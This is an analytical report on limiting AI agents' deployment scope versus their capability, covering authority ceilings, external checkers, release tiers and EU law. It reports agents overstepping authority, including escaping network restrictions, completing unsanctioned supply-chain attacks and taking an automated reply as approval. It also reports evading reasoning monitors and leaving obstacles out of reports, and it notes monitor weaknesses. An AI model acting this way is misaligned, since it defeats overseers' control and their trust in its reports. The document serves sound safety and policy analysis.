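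The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any dimension". Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone. If prices start swinging violently, the test results no longer apply. The system might then lower the agent's limits, require approval for each trade or allow only recommendations, although the agent has not changed. Any order the system authorised earlier that is still in the queue would need fresh authorisation. When the market calms down, the agent's authority can rise again, but only the principal or another authorised process can raise the ceiling on that authority.

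Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, use nearly the same structure for agents that learn new skills and change during their work. If B is the set of effects the user has allowed at most, and P′ is the authority that the system proposes to give the agent now, the agent receives:

P = P′ ∩ B

The agent gets only the authority that is in both sets. The system may reduce that authority at any time but needs specified evidence to increase it.

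The fixed ceiling matters because an agent's good record is weak evidence that it can safely have more authority. Suppose the payment agent starts with a limit of €2,000 a month and earns a higher one after each month of clean tests, up to a ceiling of €20,000. A hostile agent that can influence the tests could work its way up to the ceiling, so the company should plan for a loss of €20,000, not €2,000. To rely on a lower figure, the company needs evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a new signature from a person.

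A grant can also become outdated while the agent stays below its ceiling. Zhang and Zhang propose that the user specify which kinds of change leave the grant in force, and that any other kind suspend it. An important change can occur without altering the agent, as when it moves from drafting emails to sending them. Its model and tools can be exactly the same, but its actions now have consequences outside the company.

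Support for these designs is mostly theoretical so far. Zhang and Zhang give a proof, and Shajari tested one prototype that traded through a simulated broker.

### Other places to set a limit

Companies that buy access to a model can usually change little except its deployment scope. The developer can also choose not to train certain abilities, train the model to behave differently, or restrict who receives it.

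The case for withholding training is strongest where the possible harm is enormous, because nobody can misuse an ability that the model never acquired. This protection doesn't depend on the user or the harness, and it still works if someone steals the weights. Sharkey and colleagues warn, for example, against training a system 1,000 times larger before anyone understands similar systems at smaller scales. But withholding training removes useful abilities along with dangerous ones, and the developer has to decide before it knows what the model will be able to do. The protection can also be incomplete, because a model without hacking skills may show some if its prompt contains the manual for a hacking program. A wide deployment scope can therefore restore part of what training left out.

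Changing a model's dispositions helps inside the scope, where the other measures do little. A €20,000 limit, for example, doesn't make the agent pay the right suppliers. Dispositions also still apply wherever the model is used, including in situations that nobody listed in advance. But they are only tendencies, so they don't rule any behaviour out. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused to write harmful content, though users showed that it still could by getting around its refusals.

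A developer that restricts release can still set any other limit later. If it hosts the model, it can start with trusted testers, widen access in stages and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once it has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can deploy the model however they choose, and the developer can't take the weights back. Restricted release is less useful against accidents at the developer. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

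The strongest argument for limiting deployment scope is that it requires less knowledge than limiting capabilities. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that experts don't agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, what smaller abilities make them up or how much of each would be dangerous. Developers who want to limit capabilities have to settle at least some of these questions, but a company can remove a model's bank login without settling any of them. Limits on scope can also differ between uses of the same model in the same organisation. An army takes a different risk when it uses a model to select targets than when it uses it to transcribe old documents. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment whatever the safeguards.

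The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* goes further and says that intelligence is no longer the main security question. That claim fits Anthropic's misconfigured tests better than the Hugging Face incident, in which capable agents got past the limits OpenAI had set.

### The comparison with automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles already separate ability from permission through the operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as on dry motorways in daylight below a certain speed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to robots and agents built on language models. In one example, a robot can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, but the hospital bars it from doing so at certain hours. If the robot leaves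 its approved domain, the safety guarantees no longer apply, however well it moves. The limits can also be conditional, such as allowing the robot into a poorly lit corridor if it stays below a set speed.

This is a good model for writing down a scope because it makes the company list the conditions under which its tests are valid and decide what happens when those conditions change. Agents and vehicles also share an unsolved problem. Without any clear sign, conditions can drift away from those in which the system was approved.

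The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker on how a system leaves its domain. A car may leave its domain because it starts to rain, which doesn't depend on how well the car drives and which sensors can usually detect. An agent can leave its domain by moving to the next phase of the same task, as when it starts sending emails it had only drafted, and no sensor measures that. The more important difference is that an agent can change the conditions that were supposed to limit it, for example by obtaining a new tool, finding a login or asking another agent for help.

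### The objection from dependence

This leads to the main objection against treating scope as separate from capability.

1. Scope is independent of capability only if a limit works equally well when a more capable model replaces the old one.
2. Limits on scope consist of software, credentials and people's decisions.
3. A sufficiently capable model can get past the software, obtain the credentials or persuade the people.
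4. The more capable the model is, the more likely it is to succeed.
5. Scope is therefore not independent of capability.

Nobody disputes that limits consist of these things, and the incidents at OpenAI have shown that models can get past software limits. Persuasion is more speculative, though Stix and colleagues think it plausible that much more advanced systems will talk people into giving them wider permissions. OpenAI's long-running model provides some support for the claim that success rises with capability, although the model's greater persistence may explain part of its success.

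Sharkey and colleagues supply a useful concept for the objection. Reachable capabilities are what a system can do with its present resources plus any others it could obtain from where it is. A system such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator. The three kinds are nested:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

By their definitions, absolute capabilities and available resources are independent of each other, but reachable capabilities depend on both. The company sets the resources an agent starts with, while the possible harm depends on what capabilities the agent can reach from there.

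A simple calculation shows why a small chance of getting past the limits matters. Let L₁ be the most an agent can lose within its scope, L₂ the most it can lose outside, and w the chance that it gets outside. If the agent does as much damage as it can, the expected loss is:

(1 − w) × L₁ + w × L₂

For the payment agent, L₁ is €20,000. If L₂ is €2 million, the expected loss is €39,800 when w is 1% and €218,000 when w is 10%, even though the company's €20,000 limit is the same in both cases. The company sets L₁ directly, but w depends on the model as well as the barrier.

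More capable agents can also gain a wider deployment scope just by performing well, without bypassing any restrictions. Stix and colleagues expect that as systems improve, companies and governments will have stronger economic and strategic reasons to give them more tools, more permissions and more important work.

### What outside enforcement can and can't do

People can keep scope below capability, but only while something outside the model enforces the limit. Zhang and Zhang's system does this by checking each action before it takes effect. Their proof depends on four conditions, which are what such enforcement requires.

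| Condition | What it means for the payment agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The checker sees every protected action | No payment reaches the bank without passing through it | The agent has a second connection to the bank |
| A request covers everything the action will do | The checker knows that a step will cause a payment | The agent asks to save a file, and the accounting program pays every line in it |
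| Authority never grows when an agent passes it on | A new agent gets no more authority than the one that started it | The new agent inherits the bookkeeper's login |
| The agent can't change the checker | The payment rules are out of its reach | The rules are in a folder it can edit |

If these conditions hold, the actual effects of an action are among the effects the agent requested, which are among those it may cause now, which are among those the user has allowed at most:

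actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current authority ⊆ ceiling

No step in this chain depends on the model's capability, so the result is the same for a weak model and for one more capable than any person. That makes it the best answer to the claim that scope must always depend on capability.

The proof assumes that the conditions hold, and a more capable model is better at finding the places where they don't. Zhang and Zhang do not analyze defects in the checker itself. A company therefore has to test the barriers again with each new model, even if the scope's written limits stay the same.

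The proof also doesn't protect against an agent that persuades its principal. If an agent convinces the finance director to raise the ceiling, the higher ceiling is a valid grant, and an outside checker can only confirm that a person raised it.

Capability still matters below the ceiling. With the same €20,000 and list of suppliers, a more capable agent might find better ways to save money or more damaging ways to lose it. Zhang and Zhang say that their result doesn't show that an action serves the user's purpose, or that information can't leak through a combination of permitted actions. Shajari leaves for future work the related problem of several agents that each stay within their authority but together cause harm.

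The reply does not cover limits that exist only in the prompt or in the model's training, and a company that relies on such limits should test whether the model tends to follow them. Much of what people call scope is of this kind, such as an instruction to ask before doing anything important.

The objection is weakest for narrow scopes, because these are the easiest to enforce. For the drafting job, the company needs a copy of the accounts on a machine with no network connection, and a better model will probably just write a better report. The payment job needs a reliable checker between the agent and the bank. For the month-long job, all four conditions have to hold for 30 days across email, the bank, the internet and a growing number of agents. A more capable model could make a big difference there, even if the company changed none of the settings.

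## Scope limits in releases and law, and where they fail

A company with a payment agent has one scope to enforce, but a developer that sells a model to the public has to decide what each group of users may do with it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both kept powerful cybersecurity abilities in their models and limited who could use those abilities.

### Different limits on the same model

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards. Dataconomy (2026) reported in April that the company had restricted an earlier Mythos model to around 50 organisations. In November, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* described Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which lets vetted users do work that the company's public models might block.

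OpenAI drew a similar line for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release Astra widely but limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Selected organisations received the model first, on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying users and developers would follow within days.

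Several layers enforce this limit. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, and to refuse more of them from accounts that look risky. Classifiers check requests, and a monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

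In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for approved customers, with different safeguards and further training for security research. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes the company's claim that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Approved customers therefore get more capability as well as more permission.

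The approved group is also growing. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to the company's cyber models. These are plausible defenders, but a limit on users loosens as the list of approved users grows, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to lengthen it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

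OpenAI's pause on tool use limited a different part of the scope. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The models kept all their abilities during the pause, because OpenAI had restricted only what its own staff could do with them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

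| Decision | What the developer limited | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Which users get the looser safeguards | Anthropic still had a separate programme for vetted users in November |
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions | Approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed for general use on 17 November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The release itself | OpenAI scrapped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
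| Pause on tool use | Tools for OpenAI's own most capable models | Over since 1 October, when training resumed without internet access |

### Limits at release can come too late

Developers run a model in training, in tests and often in their own work before they release it. Each of these uses is a deployment with its own tools, data and duration. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and the agent that reached the chatbot was in training. Limits on customers would not have prevented either incident. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

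OpenAI tested its public products' safeguards after the Hugging Face incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If that is right, OpenAI already had the protection but had not applied it to the test that needed it.

Developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the model has the fewest limits when they know least about how dangerous it is.

Developers can also limit their own use of a model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now isolates its development work more strictly, encrypts saved versions of its models and monitors whole trajectories. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. On 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused.

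The September incident happened about three weeks later. Before the run, OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a reasoned argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company admitting that this argument assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI decided not to resume training it, although the training process had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

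During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Internal limits are possible, but OpenAI's had serious gaps as recently as the autumn, and outsiders have checked only some of the limits.

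### The capability beneath the limit

A limit on use leaves the model's abilities intact, so the model could do as much harm as before if the limit failed. In September, before Astra's release, AISI tested the model with one important limit, its cyber classifiers, switched off. AISI describes the tests in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The testers gave Astra a cybersecurity exercise in which another language model simulated everything that happened, so no action reached a real system. They then counted how often Astra attacked software outside the exercise to compromise the programs that depend on it, which is called a supply-chain attack.

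Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed one when the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring an agent to ask before acting therefore protects people only if someone who understands the question can refuse.

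These results seem to contradict OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra kept to its scope better than Sol did.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tries to attack surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |
| AISI: completes a supply-chain attack outside the exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

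The results may differ partly because OpenAI's first test counted attempts, while AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model would complete more attacks even if it tried no more often. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate, so skill may not explain the whole gap. The tests also put the models in different situations, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of overstepping without learning to avoid another. OpenAI had applied lessons from the Hugging Face incident in its safety work on Astra, so a good result on an imitation of that incident is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in unfamiliar cases.

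According to AISI, the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The 29.2% rate also does not apply to the product customers use, because OpenAI's classifiers are designed to block this behaviour.

That reply is sound, but it depends heavily on the classifiers. If they stop 99% of such attacks and customers' tasks resemble AISI's exercise, Sol would complete an attack in about 0.06% of runs and Astra in about 0.29%. The classifiers would have to stop about 99.8% of Astra's attacks to bring its rate down to Sol's. When a model attacks more often, more attacks get through the same safeguard, so a developer has to improve the safeguard to keep the risk from rising.

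The possible damage is also growing. In December AISI published results from a simulated company network that specialists had hardened, with no planted way in. With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a success as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The time needed fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

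The network had no security staff watching it, some of its defences were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The comparison between the two Astra models matters most for OpenAI's release limits. Both are rated "Critical", but an attacker who got past the safeguards would need much less time and money with the newer one.

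Some of those safeguards depend on reading a model's reasoning, which is becoming harder. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI observed this mostly in tests that gave that instruction, and it considers Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions on its own. The results still weaken the case for relying on such monitors to enforce a limit.

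### Models that do not keep to their scope

Many scope limits are only instructions, which a model may not follow. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. A developer can't easily solve this by narrowing the scope, because a model that ignores one limit may also ignore a tighter one.

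The decision can also count in favour of release limits. OpenAI tested for the problem, found it and gave up a planned product, which is how a release decision should work. This is better evidence for such limits than a promise to be careful. But the limits depend on the tests detecting the problem, and on a company that competes for customers being willing to act on the results.

It is less clear how much the replacement improved on GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's system card, its account of the model's safety tests, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, though, so the new model may still report its work better than GPT-6.1 did.

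GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, good results are weaker evidence that it will keep to its scope. thezvi argues that similar scores amount to falling behind, because more capable models present a greater challenge and their test results are more likely to mislead. The scores alone can't confirm this judgement about the trend.

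Training can make a large difference, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to attack software, overstepped its limits in 0.07% of graded runs without safety instructions for deployment, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At the lower rate, about seven in 10,000 runs would still go out of bounds, and one may be enough to damage someone else's system. OpenAI also added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what a user has authorised, and by default it accepts API requests only from approved networks.

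### Published weights

Restricted access, classifiers and monitors all require the developer to control how users reach the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the classifiers and retrain the model to refuse less. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce it only after learning who broke it.

People who run a published model can still limit its scope. A company that uses an open model to pay invoices can give it the same capped payments, limited credentials and outside checker as any other model. This may even be easier with an open model, because the company controls the whole system and holds all the records. But if users don't want limits, nobody else can impose any on their copy.

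Open models also give critics an argument against restricting closed ones. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This objection is strongest if open models can do what OpenAI withholds, since the limit then mainly burdens people who obey it. It is weaker if open models are well behind, because the limit then keeps attackers from capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

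In the second case the limit gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it. OpenAI says that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped develop ways to exploit 948 Linux vulnerabilities, including 588 that were previously unknown. International Business Times notes that there has been little independent verification. If defenders fix a flaw, an attacker who later downloads an equally capable open model can't use it against machines with the update installed. The advantage ends when open models catch up, and a developer can't control when that happens.

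### When better AI leads to less deployment

All these limits make agents less useful, which raises the question of whether companies should give agents wider authority. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) examines this choice with an economic model and concludes that, under some conditions, a company should respond to a better AI system by deploying AI less.

In the model, a company chooses how broadly to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). It can't immediately change three other things:

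- θ is the capability of the AI system.
- μ is how well the company's organisation and processes suit AI.
- λ is how severe the losses are if an attacker gets in, which depends on how well the company has separated its data and systems.

The company's expected profit is:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the benefit from using AI. The second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which rises faster as deployment spreads. The third is the expected loss from a breach. The fraction in this term is the chance of a breach, which grows with deployment and falls with security spending, and λαθ is the damage. The last term is the security spending.

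Capability appears in the damage term because the model's central assumption is that companies give more capable systems more authority to get more value from them, and that their controls have not caught up. Choi does not claim that a more capable system is inherently more damaging. For example, a company may give a copy of the accounts to an agent that can only draft reports, but it gives the bank login to one that can run the finance department.

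Choi first works out the best security spending for any given breadth of deployment, then substitutes it into the profit formula. When λθ is greater than 1, the most profitable breadth of deployment is:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Greater capability raises both the first term and the amount subtracted at the end. If λ is greater than 1, the subtracted amount grows faster until θ reaches λ, so improvements up to that point reduce the best level of deployment. Beyond that point, the productivity gain grows faster and the best level rises again. If λ is 1 or less, the paradox does not arise.

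The table shows the results for illustrative values of μ = 2 and λ = 2. Its last column holds authority fixed at the level that suited a system with θ = 1, so the damage term no longer grows with capability.

| Capability (θ) | Best deployment with no security risk | Best deployment when authority grows with capability | Best deployment when authority stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
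| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 | 4.17 |
| 8 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 8.17 |

In this model, when authority grows with capability, doubling capability from 1 to 2 lowers the best level of deployment from 1.17 to 1.00. Profit also falls, so the company would keep its old system even if the better one were free. Capability has to more than triple before the company is as well off as it was with the old system. When authority stays fixed, every improvement in capability leads to wider deployment. Limits on authority therefore make a better system worth using, although they are usually described as a cost of safety.

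The last column is too optimistic in assuming that the company gets the full benefit of a more capable system without giving it more authority, since the model's premise is that the most valuable uses require that authority. A company that won't let its agent pay suppliers, for example, also loses the time the agent would have saved. Making an agent more capable without giving it more authority therefore helps most in work that doesn't need the extra access.

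Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently. As Choi acknowledges, the surveys don't show that companies give more authority to more capable systems, so the model's central assumption remains plausible but untested. The model also covers only breaches by attackers. An agent's own mistakes could cause similar damage, and spending on security would not necessarily make them less likely.

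A company that maximises its own profit also ignores other people's losses. Suppose a breach costs the company λ = 1 and costs its customers and suppliers another 1 in total. With θ = 2 and μ = 2, the company's best deployment level is 2.17. Counting everyone's losses raises λ to 2 and lowers the best level to 1.00. This is the usual economic case for regulation or liability, and it applies even to a company that calculates its own risks perfectly.

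### Two control points in EU law

The European Union's AI Act regulates both what people use AI for and what models can do. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models later in the negotiations.

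| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Intended use | General capability, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk |
| Who has most of the duties | The provider of the system | The developer of the model |
| Dates of application | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

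The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The model's developer must then evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Training compute is easy to count and available before release, but it measures capability only roughly. Better tools or a better harness can make an agent more capable without further training.

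Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to their tendency to trust its output too much, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

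Gardhouse and colleagues consider this approach ill-suited to agents that are meant to work largely without people. But Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so a provider could try to comply by using a good monitor, requiring approval for irreversible actions and providing a reliable way to stop the agent. It is harder to meet the requirement that oversight be effective. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests that an approval button would not be enough to prove that oversight is effective.

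Intended use is also an imperfect guide to how much authority an agent has. An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk under the Act, even if it can't send an email. Paying invoices is not a listed use, so an agent that pays suppliers is not high-risk merely because it can empty the company's bank account. This makes sense for a law meant to protect people's rights as well as their safety, but it leaves many powerful agents outside Article 14.

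The Act also assumes that people can define the boundaries of a system when they deploy it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents undermine both assumptions because they adapt and act in settings their providers did not foresee. A provider may describe a general agent as an office assistant, and a customer may later use it to screen job applicants. The Act can make that customer responsible as the new provider, but the customer may know little about how the model works.

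The rules for models fill some of these gaps because they apply however a model is eventually used, and they also apply to developers who publish weights. Open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. If they do, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks, although it can't control what users do with their copies.

The Act is harder to apply to internal testing. It excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A test that its designers believed was sealed, but that reached real companies by mistake, does not fit clearly into either category.
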